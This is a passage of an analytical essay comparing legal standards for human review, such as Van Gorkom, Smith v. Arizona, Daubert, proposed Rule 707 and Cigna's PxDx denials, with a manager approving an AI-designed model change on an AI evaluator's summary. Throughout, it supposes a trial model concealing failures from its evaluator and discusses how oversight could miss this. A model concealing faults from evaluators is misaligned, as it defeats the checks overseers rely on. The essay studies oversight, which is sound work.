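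These rules come from different legal systems but largely agree that a reviewer needs competence, information, time and the power to depart from the machine's output. The 2018 guidelines, the ICO and the AI Act all require competence and authority. Under the guidelines and the ICO's guidance, reviewers should also consider all the relevant data. The legal texts contain less about time. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper on human oversight by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, covers it most fully. The paper offers practical advice, not a legal interpretation. The EDPS wants organisations to give reviewers enough time, training and decisions they can understand.

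The manager does reasonably well on three of these conditions if she knows the field, has an afternoon and can refuse, but she does less well on information. A loan officer can read everything in one applicant's file, but nobody will read all 4,000 transcripts, so she could not literally follow a rule that required "all the relevant data". She would need access to any transcript she chose, plus some that the evaluator had not selected.

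Her power to refuse may also be weaker in practice than it appears. The EDPS notes that reviewers sometimes hold back from overruling a machine because they fear the consequences if it later proves right. A manager who delays a profitable change because of a vague worry takes a personal risk. If she approves it on the evaluator's recommendation and it goes wrong, she can at least say that the tests found no problems.

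The larger difficulty is that a reviewer can meet all four conditions and still follow every score. A loan officer might have ten years' experience, the complete file, an hour for each application and written permission to overrule the software, yet never overrule it in a year. She may have studied every file and agreed each time, or she may have looked at the score, decided, and spent the rest of the hour writing reasons to fit it. She meets the four conditions either way because they describe her circumstances, while the own-consideration test depends on how she reached each decision.

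Something like this happened in Durham, England, where police began using a tool in 2017 that rated suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers still made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but according to the EDPS they frequently followed the tool's recommendation. The EDPS considers a process automated in effect if a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. This seems right, and it fits experiments on people who see a machine's advice before making up their own minds. But it is hard to observe why someone agreed with a machine, and the loan officer may not be sure of her own reasons.

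Her employer could get some evidence by occasionally giving her a file with a score it knows is wrong. If she studies the files and would catch four out of five such errors, she would miss three in a row less than 1 percent of the time, so missing all three would be strong evidence that she was following the score. A company could test its manager the same way, with a summary that leaves out a serious failure recorded in the transcripts, as long as it stopped any approval from taking effect.

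The EDPS recommends presuming that a system is deciding by itself wherever people rely heavily on its recommendations, unless there is evidence of this kind. A manager who has approved every change her evaluator recommended would have to show that she had examined those changes. Until she could, the company would have to test the evaluator as thoroughly as if nobody checked its recommendations.

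## Company directors who rely on expert advice: Smith v. Van Gorkom

A loan officer who follows every score may have good reason to, if she has checked how often the scores are right. The European rules on automated decisions give her little credit for checking, but it would count for much more in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. Company directors routinely approve prices and contracts they could not have worked out themselves. If shareholders sue, Delaware's judges ask whether the directors had good grounds for trusting whoever did the work.

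### A two-hour meeting on a Saturday

Trans Union was a Chicago company that leased railway cars. In September 1980 its chairman and chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, who was nearing retirement, decided to look for a buyer. He settled on a price of $55 a share, or about $690 million. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found that he based this price only on a buyer's ability to borrow much of the money and repay most of the loan from Trans Union's cash flow within about five years. He had not worked out what the company was worth. He took the proposal to Jay Pritzker, a takeover specialist he knew socially, who wanted the board's answer within three days.

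Van Gorkom called a special meeting for Saturday 20 September without telling most of the directors what it was about. He spoke for 20 minutes. The directors had no written summary and no document supporting the price, and the merger agreement arrived too late for anyone to study. Van Gorkom did not tell them that he had suggested the $55 price himself, or how he had chosen it. All but two of the senior managers had opposed the deal when they heard about it an hour before the board met. The board approved it after about two hours. Neither Van Gorkom nor any other director had read the agreement when he signed it that evening at a party for the opening of the Chicago Lyric Opera.

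Shareholders sued, and the trial judge sided with the directors. Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that directors made a decision on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that it was best for the company, and they do not normally second-guess it. But the presumption fails if the directors were grossly negligent in gathering the important information reasonably available to them. The Delaware Supreme Court held, by three votes to two, that Trans Union's directors had been grossly negligent in this way.

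Nobody doubted that the board had approved the sale, which went ahead, so the decision passed the authority test. The dispute was about whether the directors had to compensate the shareholders. Few directors would have to today because, as the State of Delaware explains, companies may now adopt charters that free directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty.

### A figure that answered a different question

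The directors could have questioned Donald Romans, the chief financial officer, at the meeting. He told them that $55 was at the low end of the range he considered fair. His department had estimated that a buyer could afford to pay $55 to $65 using borrowed money. He warned them that this was not a valuation, and that his staff had been looking for ways "to justify a price". According to the Delaware Supreme Court, no director asked why $55 was at the bottom of his range, asked to see the study, or asked whether his department could assess the fairness of the price in the remaining 36 hours.

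Romans's arithmetic may have been sound, but he was working on a different question from the one before the board. A manager could make the board's mistake with an AI evaluator's report that the trial model passed 97 percent of its safety tests. Perhaps the tests measured whether the model refuses harmful requests, while the change mainly affects how it behaves when it works for hours unsupervised. She could discover this by asking what the tests measured, without rerunning any of them.

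The directors also argued that Pritzker was offering $17 a share more than the market price of about $38. But they had long believed that the market undervalued the company, so the market price was a poor measure of its value. In addition, they argued that other bidders had 90 days to offer more, which would test the price better than any study. The justices replied that the agreement, as signed, barred Trans Union from seeking other offers or giving bidders confidential information. A manager who approves a change because later monitoring will reveal any fault is making a similar argument, which is good only if the monitoring could detect the fault and the company could still undo the change.

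Justice John McNeilly, dissenting, thought that directors this experienced, who knew the company well, could decide quickly. That is reasonable for decisions about Trans Union's railway cars, but the directors had never before considered selling the company. The price may have been fair, since no better firm offer survived, but the majority judged the directors only by what they could have known on 20 September, as the justified-reliance test would.

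### The conditions in section 141(e)

The directors also invoked section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law. Under the current text of the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, a director is "fully protected in relying in good faith" on the company's records and on reports from its officers, employees and board committees. She may also rely in good faith on "any other person", such as an outside valuer or lawyer, if she reasonably believes that the matter is within that person's professional or expert competence and the person was selected "with reasonable care by or on behalf of the corporation".

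Good faith requires more than honesty. In *Van Gorkom*, the Delaware Supreme Court held that a report must concern the matter the board is deciding and must merit "good faith, not blind, reliance". Van Gorkom's talk did not qualify because he knew so little about the agreement he was describing, nor did Romans's remarks, because they were not about the company's value. The court did not require an outside valuation and accepted that a company's own staff are often better placed to value it.

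The competence condition depends on what the director reasonably believes, so she keeps her protection if she hires a respected valuer who makes a subtle mistake. This is the clearest legal form of the justified-reliance test, because the director has to judge the expert and notice obvious faults but does not have to redo the expert's work.

The Walt Disney Company's hiring of Michael Ovitz as president in 1995 led to a dispute over how obvious a fault must be. Ovitz left little more than a year later with about $130 million in severance. Graef Crystal, a pay expert, had advised the board on the contract, but neither he nor the directors had calculated the cost of dismissing Ovitz early. Crystal later said he wished they had calculated it.

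In the Delaware Supreme Court's *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), the justices accepted that the cost was important and that the board could have calculated it. They still presumed that the directors had relied on Crystal properly, and held that his regrets did not rebut this. Shareholders who want to attack reliance on an expert must allege specific facts showing, for example, that:

- the directors did not in fact rely on the expert;
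- they did not rely in good faith;
- they did not reasonably believe that the advice was within the expert's competence;
- nobody chose the expert with reasonable care, and the directors were to blame for this;
- they failed to consider something so obvious that the failure was grossly negligent, whatever the expert advised;
- the decision was so unconscionable that it amounted to waste or fraud.

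The justices found the shareholders' allegations not specific enough, but they called the board's methods "casual, if not sloppy and perfunctory", as FindLaw reports, and let the shareholders try again. After a 37-day trial, the judge found that the directors had not breached their duties. Delaware's standard is therefore forgiving. A company that wants to know whether its manager had good grounds for approving an AI-designed change should probably ask for more than the absence of gross negligence.

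Delaware's trial court has also refused this defence to directors with a personal stake in the decision. Uebler's *Reinterpreting Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law* (2010) describes the case of Adam Jerney, one of a group of drug-company directors who voted themselves bonuses. He had relied on pay consultants, but the court made him return his $3 million. Uebler objects that the statute contains no such exception, and that an honest director should not have to guarantee an expert's work. He is right about the wording, but people with a stake in the answer can choose a compliant expert or stop asking questions once they hear what they want. A manager whose bonus depends on adopting the change has an incentive to do the same.

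### A board with an AI-produced valuation

Suppose a board has to decide whether to accept a $1.7 billion offer for its company. The evening before the meeting, the directors receive a 60-page report in which an AI system values the company at $1.67 billion.

Directors could start with the valuation's assumptions. One common method divides next year's cash flow by the return investors demand minus the expected growth rate. If next year's cash flow is $100 million, investors demand 9 percent and growth is 3 percent, the company is worth $100 million divided by 0.06, or about $1.67 billion. At 4 percent growth it is worth $2 billion, and the offer looks poor. A director who cannot build a valuation model can still ask where the 3 percent came from. If she does not, her reliance on the valuation looks rather like the Trans Union board's reliance on Romans.

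She should also ask what instructions the system received. Romans had been looking for ways to justify a price, and a system told to do the same will probably find some. A banker who has heard the offer can't forget it, but the board can run the system again on the same accounts without mentioning it. If the valuation rises to $2.1 billion, the offer probably influenced the first answer.

Competence is harder to establish. A banker has qualifications, former clients and a reputation to lose. An AI system may have none of these, so the directors would need its record on comparable tasks, such as valuing similar companies that were later sold. The sales would have to be more recent than the system's training data, or it might have learned the prices. Few similar companies are sold in a year, so the record would be short. Even if the system came within 10 percent of the price in all of 12 sales,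 its true error rate could be much higher than zero, because a system that misses by more than 10 percent in 22 percent of sales would do this well about one time in twenty.

Human valuers do not have especially good track records either. Uebler quotes a Delaware judge's complaint that experts can use the same data to support "wildly divergent valuations". The directors need some reason to believe the system is competent at this task, though not the known error rate that a court may ask about before admitting expert evidence. Fluent prose is a poor reason. Good results on other tasks are also weak evidence, because an AI system can be excellent at summarising contracts and unreliable at forecasting cash flow.

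The manager's position is worse than the directors', because a company eventually sells for a price, but she may never find out whether a trial model concealed something. Her evaluator's record would have to come from transcripts that people had read closely, or from faults that someone had planted. If those transcripts all covered short coding tasks, she would learn little from them about a model that runs experiments for days.

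Perhaps nobody selected the system, and an analyst just used whatever came with the office software. Even if the finance department compared several systems and chose the best, the supplier could replace the underlying model a month later, leaving the board to rely on a system nobody had examined. Pierluigi Matera argues on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) that directors who delegate oversight to an AI system and never revisit whether their reliance is reasonable may get little protection. He expects judges to ask about validation and periodic review, not to assess the algorithm.

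Directors may rely on AI without intending to. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence (2026)* notes that they already use it to get through board papers and to draft challenging questions for meetings. A director who reads only a chatbot's summary of a banker's valuation may have trouble showing that she relied on the banker. The Trans Union directors lost partly because they asked so few questions. Good questions in the minutes will be weaker evidence of attention if AI wrote them, though they still help if the director understands the answers.

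### Whether an AI system can be an adviser

All this assumes that a director can rely on an AI system under section 141(e). The Delaware Code requires every director to be "a natural person", meaning a human being, while an adviser need only be a "person", which in law normally includes firms such as investment banks. An AI system is not a person in either sense. An article on Mondaq argues that the statute assumes human expertise and accountability, so a board's reliance "has to run through the humans who use and validate AI".

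Delaware's courts have offered little guidance. Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026) reported in May, in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*, that none had yet decided even a claim that a board had failed to oversee the risks of AI. The legislature could settle the matter by amending the section, as it did in 1987, when it extended the section from accountants and appraisers to advisers of every kind. One argument for extending it to AI is that if a system's valuations proved more accurate than bankers' over many sales, a rule that protected only reliance on bankers would push boards towards worse advice.

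For now, treating AI as a tool behind a human adviser seems better. It fits the statute's wording, and boards already rely on valuers who use spreadsheets. It also gives directors an adviser they can question, who has a reputation at stake and can refuse to sign off on a figure he doubts. Montagnani and Passador (2026), writing about the EU, reach a similar view. They would defer to directors only where AI tools "mediate, rather than substitute for, human judgment". Hinks (2026), in *Directors ‘should be liable’ for AI boardroom use*, reports a proposal by two Italian professors to hold directors liable unless they can show that they understood and documented AI's role in a decision.

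A chief financial officer could paste the AI system's $1.67 billion valuation into a slide and present it as his own view, and the board would then appear to be relying on an officer's report. But in *Van Gorkom*, the court did not count Van Gorkom's presentation as a report, even though he was an officer, because he had not read the agreement. By the same reasoning, a financial officer who has not checked the valuation has not given the board a report of his own to rely on.

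The adviser also needs to know how to check an AI system's work. A banker who has valued companies for 20 years may not know how to find an invented figure among 3,000 inputs, or how much the system's answer changes between runs. Goodwin (2026), a law firm, advises that directors who rely on AI to be reasonably informed must also be reasonably informed about the AI. This is a lot to ask of every director, but directors could reasonably expect it of the adviser and ask him how he checked the system's work. The analyst could check the AI evaluator for the manager in the same way if he had tested it against transcripts he had read himself, and if she asked him which kinds of failure he had looked for.

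## Expert witnesses who vouch for tests they did not run: Smith v. Arizona

Questioning an analyst about test results is useful only if he knows how they were produced. If he only read them in a file, as the manager did, he can do little more than repeat them. American criminal courts have faced this problem because prosecutors rely on forensic laboratories to prove what a drug is, and the analyst who ran the tests does not always testify.

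### "According to the notes, yes"

In December 2019, police in Yuma County, Arizona, found Jason Smith in a shed with a large quantity of what looked like drugs. Elizabeth Rast, an analyst at the state crime laboratory, tested eight items. She typed notes on each test and signed a report that identified methamphetamine, marijuana and cannabis. She had left the laboratory by the time of the trial, for reasons nobody explained. Three weeks before trial, prosecutors replaced her as a witness with Greggory Longoni, another analyst from the laboratory, who had played no part in the case. They told the court that he would give an "independent opinion" on Rast's tests, and that they expected him "to have the same conclusion".

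Longoni went through four of the items using Rast's notes. He described her methods, told the jury she had followed the laboratory's procedures, and then gave his own opinion of what each item was. When the prosecutor asked whether Rast had run a blank, a check that the equipment was clean, he answered, "According to the notes, yes." The jury convicted Smith.

The Sixth Amendment gives a criminal defendant the right "to be confronted with the witnesses against him". Prosecutors therefore cannot normally use an absent person's statement to prove that what she said is true, if she made it mainly as evidence for a trial. The exception is when she is unavailable and the defendant has already had a chance to cross-examine her. Arizona argued that it had not used Rast's notes to prove that their contents were true, because the jury heard them only to understand the basis of Longoni's opinion.

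In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), all nine U.S. Supreme Court justices voted to set aside the state court's decision. Justice Kagan, writing for the majority, held that when an absent analyst's statement must be true to support an expert's opinion, the prosecutor is offering it as true. Longoni could identify the drugs only because he believed what Rast had written. Kagan called him Rast's "mouthpiece" and reasoned that his opinion would have been worthless if Rast had lied about her work.

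Nobody showed that Longoni was rubber-stamping. He had read the notes, had the training to understand them and could have disagreed, so he arguably passes the own-consideration test. But a careful reader can find only the faults that appear in the record. Suppose 2 in every 100 laboratory reports are wrong. In one, the notes show that the analyst skipped the blank. In the other, the analyst mixed up two samples without noticing, and her notes look perfect. A careful reader can catch the first mistake and halve the error rate, but ten more careful readers would not reduce it further. The manager who spends an afternoon on a summary has the same problem, and more steps separate her from the tests.

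### What cross-examination is meant to expose

The rule that Arizona tried to get around came from two earlier cases. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), prosecutors used sworn certificates to prove that a powder was cocaine and did not call the analysts who signed them. The prosecutors argued that neutral scientific testing should be treated differently from ordinary testimony. The Supreme Court rejected this argument 5–4. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that cross-examination could reveal which tests an analyst had run, how error-prone they were and whether the analyst had the skill to interpret the results. The New York Times quoted him as saying that cross-examination should weed out "not only the fraudulent analyst, but the incompetent one as well".

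In *Bullcoming v. New Mexico* (2011), a drunk-driving case, the analyst who had measured the driver's blood alcohol was on unpaid leave by the time of the trial, so the state called a colleague who had similar qualifications and knew how that type of test worked. The Supreme Court held that this was not enough. The colleague could not tell the jury what the analyst had seen or done, and questioning him could not reveal mistakes or lies in the analyst's certificate, or whether misconduct explained the leave.

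A year later, in *Williams v. Illinois*, an expert testified that a rape suspect's DNA matched a profile from a private laboratory. She did not know how the laboratory had produced the profile. Five justices rejected the argument that the profile was presented only as the basis of her opinion. The defendant still lost, because one of the five thought the laboratory's report was too informal to count as testimony. Courts disagreed about the argument until *Smith* settled it.

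All these decisions follow a 2004 ruling in which the justices held that the Sixth Amendment requires reliability to be tested by cross-examination, and that a judge's belief that a statement is reliable cannot replace that test. This is stricter than the rule for company directors, who may rely on a competent adviser whom nobody has cross-examined. Even if Arizona had excellent grounds for trusting Rast, it could not have used any testimonial statements she made without giving Smith a chance to question her.

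Cross-examination can also fail. Annie Dookhan, a chemist at a state drug laboratory in Massachusetts, admitted in 2012 that she had reported results for samples she had not tested. She had testified in many trials by then, and defence lawyers had not exposed her. Her colleagues had noticed that she got through far more samples than anyone else, which no single set of notes would have shown. Prosecutors eventually dropped more than 21,000 cases. Questioning the person who did the work is probably better at finding weaknesses in a method than at catching a determined liar, so a company would also want to look for patterns across many results.

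Justice Alito, joined by Chief Justice Roberts, agreed that Arizona's ruling could not stand but called Kagan's reasoning a "crippling wound on modern evidence law". He pointed out that every expert relies on facts that other people established, and that in 1807 an English court let surveyors testify about whether a ship they had never seen was seaworthy. Kagan had suggested that an expert like Longoni could answer a hypothetical question instead, and the prosecutor could then prove separately that its assumptions were true. Alito replied that lawyers had abandoned such questions for good reasons. As an example, he quoted a question more than 200 words long from the trial of the man who shot President Garfield.

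Kagan answered that most of what experts rely on, such as textbooks and scientific studies, raises no serious problem because nobody wrote it for use at a trial. She left the Arizona courts to decide whether Rast had written her notes for a trial or for another purpose, such as the laboratory's own quality control. An AI evaluator's report on a particular change is much closer to Rast's signed report than to a textbook, because the company produces it to support the approval. That gives a signer more reason to want someone who can answer for it.

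### When a machine produces the result

If an AI system had tested the drugs and written the report, Smith might have had no right under the Sixth Amendment to challenge it in this way. American appeals courts have generally held that a machine's raw output is not a witness's statement. In *United States v. Washington* (2007), another drunk-driving case, technicians ran a driver's blood through a machine that separates and measures chemicals. The laboratory's director explained the printouts in court, and the technicians did not testify. The federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit held that the data came from the machine, not the technicians, and that the defendant had no right to confront a machine because it is not a witness.

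In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), the Ninth Circuit applied similar reasoning to hearsay, which is an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it says is true. The defendant, charged with entering the country illegally, said border agents had arrested him on the Mexican side. Prosecutors showed the jury a Google Earth image with a marker north of the border, at the coordinates the agents had recorded. The court held that the marker was not hearsay because the program had placed it, so no person had asserted anything. If a person had placed and labelled it, it would have been an assertion and potentially hearsay. A defendant could still challenge the program's reliability, but under different rules.

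This makes sense for a map marker. Nobody can put a program under oath, it has no motive to shift blame to someone else, and a technician can check whether it places markers correctly. In these respects it resembles the fixed rules that a manager can inspect once. (Justice Sonia Sotomayor noted in *Bullcoming* that the justices had not decided whether a state could use raw machine data alongside an expert's testimony.)

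But the reasoning does not depend on how simple the machine is. The blood machine measured chemicals, and a person decided what the measurements meant. An AI evaluator that reads a transcript and concludes that the trial model concealed nothing is doing the person's job. If courts treated that conclusion like a printout, a defendant would have less protection as machines took over more of the interpretation, because the AI systems would not face cross-examination as the human analysts they replaced would have.

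Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, argued in *Machine Testimony* (2017) that a machine's output can mislead because of choices its programmers made, the data it received or the way someone operated it. She proposed safeguards suited to machines, such as access to the software and the chance to test it before trial. Jeffrey Bellin of Vanderbilt points out, in an article abstract reproduced in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum 2026), that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty. The officer would normally face a hearsay objection if he repeated what a neighbour had told him. Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, which courts could then admit or exclude under the existing exceptions.

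The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules takes a different view. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, its chair, Judge Furman (2026), explains that the hearsay rule probably does not apply to AI, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. This is a weak reason for leaving AI out of the rule, since courts exclude many statements by people who have died partly because those people cannot be cross-examined. The committee's better argument is that the problems with AI output resemble those with expert evidence, so judges should ask whether the method behind the output is reliable.

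A reviewer can also check an AI evaluator in ways that no lawyer could check Rast's memory of the laboratory work. The reviewer can run the evaluator again on the same transcript, change one detail to see whether the verdict changes, or give it a transcript with a known fault. But these checks require access to the evaluator, so a manager who has only the summary cannot run them.

### Daubert and the test of a method

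Federal judges have assessed the reliability of expert evidence under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* since 1993. Two families had sued the maker of Bendectin, a morning sickness drug, alleging that it caused their sons' birth defects. The lower courts excluded the families' experts because other scientists did not generally accept their methods. The Supreme Court held that general acceptance was only one consideration and returned the case to the appeals court, where the families lost again. Under *Daubert*, a judge should also ask whether the method can be tested and has been, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it is wrong, and whether standards control its use.

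These factors apply fairly easily to an AI evaluator. Testing it on transcripts that people had already graded would also give an error rate. For peer review, people outside the company would examine the rubric and the test results. The standards would include a fixed rubric and fixed settings, so that an analyst could not keep adjusting them until a favoured change passed. General acceptance would count for less than usual, because companies may all use AI graders only because people cannot read so many transcripts.

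The current version of Federal Rule of Evidence 702 contains the basic requirements. The party offering an expert must show that it is more likely than not that:

- the expert's specialised knowledge will help the judge or jury;
- the testimony is based on sufficient facts or data;
- it is the product of reliable principles and methods;
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case.

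The last requirement guards against what Furman's committee calls "function creep", the use of a method for a purpose its makers did not intend. The Trans Union board's use of Romans's estimate had the same problem.

The phrase "more likely than not" entered the rule in 2023. Furman explains that many courts had been treating the requirements as questions of how much weight evidence deserved, which are for the jury, when a judge should first have decided whether the jury could hear it at all. Companies can easily make the same mistake. The analyst warns in the summary that nobody has tested the evaluator on long tasks, and leaves the manager to allow for it. But the manager has already read that the trial model passed, and she may not know how much to discount that result. It would be better for someone else to decide whether the evaluator is good enough for this kind of change before anyone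 sees its results.

Under Rule 703, an expert can base her opinion on material that would be inadmissible by itself, including hearsay, if experts in her field would reasonably rely on it. She normally cannot pass that material on to the jury unless its value in helping them assess her opinion substantially outweighs the risk of prejudice. The rule resembles the justified-reliance test but is easier to satisfy in one respect, because the expert need not have checked the source if her profession reasonably relies on material of that kind. If every AI company relied on untested graders, an analyst could point to that custom to defend her reliance on them, although a judge could still find it unreasonable.

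Since *Smith*, lower courts have disagreed about how far prosecution experts may use Rule 703. Some think the decision only stops an expert from telling the jury what an absent analyst wrote. According to a survey for Furman's committee, most seem to hold that the expert may not rely on a testimonial report at all. The stricter reading fits Kagan's reasoning better. If Longoni had said only that Item 26 was marijuana, without mentioning Rast's notes, his opinion would still have depended on them, and the jury would have known even less about why he held it.

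### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 applies when a human expert uses AI to reach an opinion. It does not clearly apply when a party offers the AI's output without an expert, for instance through a witness who ran a facial-recognition system but does not know how it works. The committee drafted Rule 707 to cover this situation. Under the original text, as printed by Law360, "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert witness would have to meet the four requirements of Rule 702 if those requirements would apply to a human witness giving the same evidence. The original text exempted "basic scientific instruments", and the version released for comment changed "basic" to "simple".

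Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee voted eight to one in May 2025 to publish the draft, with the Justice Department against. Comments closed in February 2026. Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a public-interest law firm, pointed out that the phrase, read literally, covers a computer printout. Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association called the rule redundant because existing rules on experts already deal with sophisticated computer analysis. A few commenters thought there was no problem to solve yet, but the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that the problem was already occurring, especially in criminal cases.

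The Washington Legal Foundation also feared that the rule would encourage unreliable evidence. Another worry was that it would invite parties to replace a human expert, whom the other side can question, with a machine. Roth responded that "the status quo already allows this", as quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. She was right that the gap already exists, since the rule would have added a requirement where there is no clear one now. The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* also supports the rule, on the ground that AI output often serves the same purpose as expert testimony.

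In May 2026 the committee rewrote the draft to refer to "artificial intelligence" and require notice to the other side. Commenters had disagreed about whether anyone should be able to use AI evidence without an expert to explain it. Under the new version, a party would ordinarily have to provide an expert who can explain how the system reliably produced the result. In "exceptional circumstances" a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. Some people had suggested that AI might one day be "self-validating", but that would be circular unless something outside the system confirmed its results.

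The draft's explanatory note is more useful to a signer than the rule itself. It suggests that judges ask whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, whether people independent of the developer have evaluated it, what records it keeps and deletes, and whether someone can reproduce or audit its output. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, a judge should usually find that the method has not been shown to be reliable. But an expert could overcome this by explaining how the developer trained the system and showing, with validation studies, that it is rarely wrong. This is a sensible compromise for AI evaluators, because requiring an explanation for every verdict would rule out nearly all of them.

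The committee did not send the revised draft forward. It planned to hear from technology experts in the autumn, and Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes an October symposium on whether the rule is needed. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project. Ontario may move faster. Wilbur (2026), in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, reported that the province expected to have the text of its draft rules in November.

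### Questions for the person who signs

None of these rules binds a company approving a change to its own models, but a company could borrow the method. Before the manager signs, a colleague who opposes the AI-designed change could have half an hour to question her about the evaluation. He might ask what the evaluator counted as concealment, whether it read the trial model's private reasoning or only its messages, how many transcripts it found doubtful, and whether it would give the same verdicts if the analyst ran it again.

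The manager does not need to know all of this herself. Kagan accepted that Longoni could describe how his laboratory normally worked, and the manager could likewise explain how the company normally tests a model and bring in the analyst for the rest. If the analyst set up the evaluator, he can explain the rubric and the settings, but he may have no answer when the colleague asks why a particular transcript passed. Someone then has to read that transcript, or show from earlier tests that the evaluator is usually right about transcripts like it.

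If nobody can do either, the manager could still sign honestly by using the form Kagan suggested for experts. She would state that the change is worth adopting *if* the evaluator's findings are correct. That statement is her own judgment about a trade-off she has considered and can defend. Somebody else would then have to establish that the findings are correct before the change took effect. A plain signature on the summary leaves out this condition. If the colleague asked her whether the trial model had concealed anything, she could at best answer, as Longoni did about the blank, that according to the summary it had not.

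## Doctors at Cigna, and experiments on reviewers who see a machine's verdict first

Greggory Longoni at least read another analyst's notes before vouching for her results, but doctors at the American health insurer Cigna signed hundreds of thousands of claim denials, apparently without opening the patients' files.

In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described a Cigna system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Cigna kept a list of the diagnoses for which it would pay for each test or treatment. Software compared every incoming claim with the list and passed any mismatch to one of Cigna's medical directors, the doctors the company employs to review claims. They signed the refusals electronically in batches. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor said, adding that submitting 50 took about ten seconds.

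Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. A proper review could cost a few hundred dollars, as much as many of the tests themselves, so Cigna had often found it cheaper to pay the claim until PxDx made refusals cheap. In 2014 Cigna estimated that adding one nerve test to the list would let it refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, and it went on to add the test.

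According to Cigna's internal records, its doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in two months, which would have taken her about five working years at five minutes per claim.

She also signed the refusal of a $350 vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, a physician. His doctor had suspected a deficiency, and the test confirmed it. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor wrote to uphold the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he would probably have needed a test to document one. Consulting the file therefore did not guarantee a sensible decision either. An outside reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test.

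Cigna expected only 5 percent of patients to appeal. Suppose 10 percent of the 300,000 refusals were wrong and patients appealed 5 percent of those. Even if all of these appeals succeeded, Cigna would reverse only 1,500 refusals, or half a percent, and the system would look very reliable. ProPublica later reported that patients in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five refusals to authorise treatment in advance, and that about 80 percent of those appeals succeeded. These were different decisions, and people probably appeal more often when they have a good case, but the lack of an appeal is clearly weak evidence that a refusal was correct.

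Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screening, that the review happens after treatment so nobody goes without care, and that it was incorrect to say its doctors reject claims without examining them.

The refusals pass the authority test because the medical directors had the power to refuse, but at 1.2 seconds each they can hardly pass the own-consideration test. Cigna's best defence is probably justified reliance, because the list is a fixed rule that a doctor could study once and then trust. But studying it would justify only her belief that two codes did not match. By signing, she certified that the test was medically unnecessary, which can depend on information in the file that the codes leave out.

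### The lawsuit and California's 2024 law

Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in 2023. Their health plans required a medical director to decide whether care was necessary, and Cigna argued that it met this requirement because its directors used the software. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that Judge Dale Drozd found this reading conflicted with the plans' plain language, since it would let software decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He let claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition continue, but dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified the terms that entitled them to payment. He was deciding only whether the patients had a plausible case, so he has not ruled on what the doctors did.

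In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna stated that its directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information" before approving a refusal. It also said the figure of 1.2 seconds was inaccurate, but did not offer another. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx was an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether some services were medically necessary.

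By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and only two of the six named patients remained in the case. Both sides proposed in their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) to argue until March 2027 about whether those two can represent other patients. The court had earlier set a trial for November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

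California law already allowed only a licensed physician or another competent health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary. *California SB 1120* (2024) requires that person to decide "by reviewing and considering" the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's clinical history where applicable, and the patient's individual circumstances. Software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Insurers may still use software in their reviews, but the software must not rely solely on data about groups of patients, and state officials can inspect it. The law also covers reviews after treatment, so an insurer could not defend a system like PxDx by pointing out that the patient had already had the test.

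This law is close to the own-consideration test, and more specific than most of the European rules on meaningful human involvement. But it sets no minimum time and does not require the insurer to record what the doctor opened. *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025), guidance from the California Department of Insurance, deals largely with discrimination and adds neither requirement. A doctor who opens each file for three seconds would probably break the law, but a patient would have trouble proving it.

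The ban on decisions by software covers refusing, delaying and changing care, but does not mention approving it. That makes sense for insurance, where a wrong refusal does the most harm to the patient. A rule on AI-designed changes would need to focus on approvals instead, because a wrong approval is the greater danger there.

### Radiologists who received wrong suggestions

A review lasting 1.2 seconds is too short for careful judgment, so experiments on experts who examined each case themselves are a better guide to how the manager might judge with an afternoon for the review.

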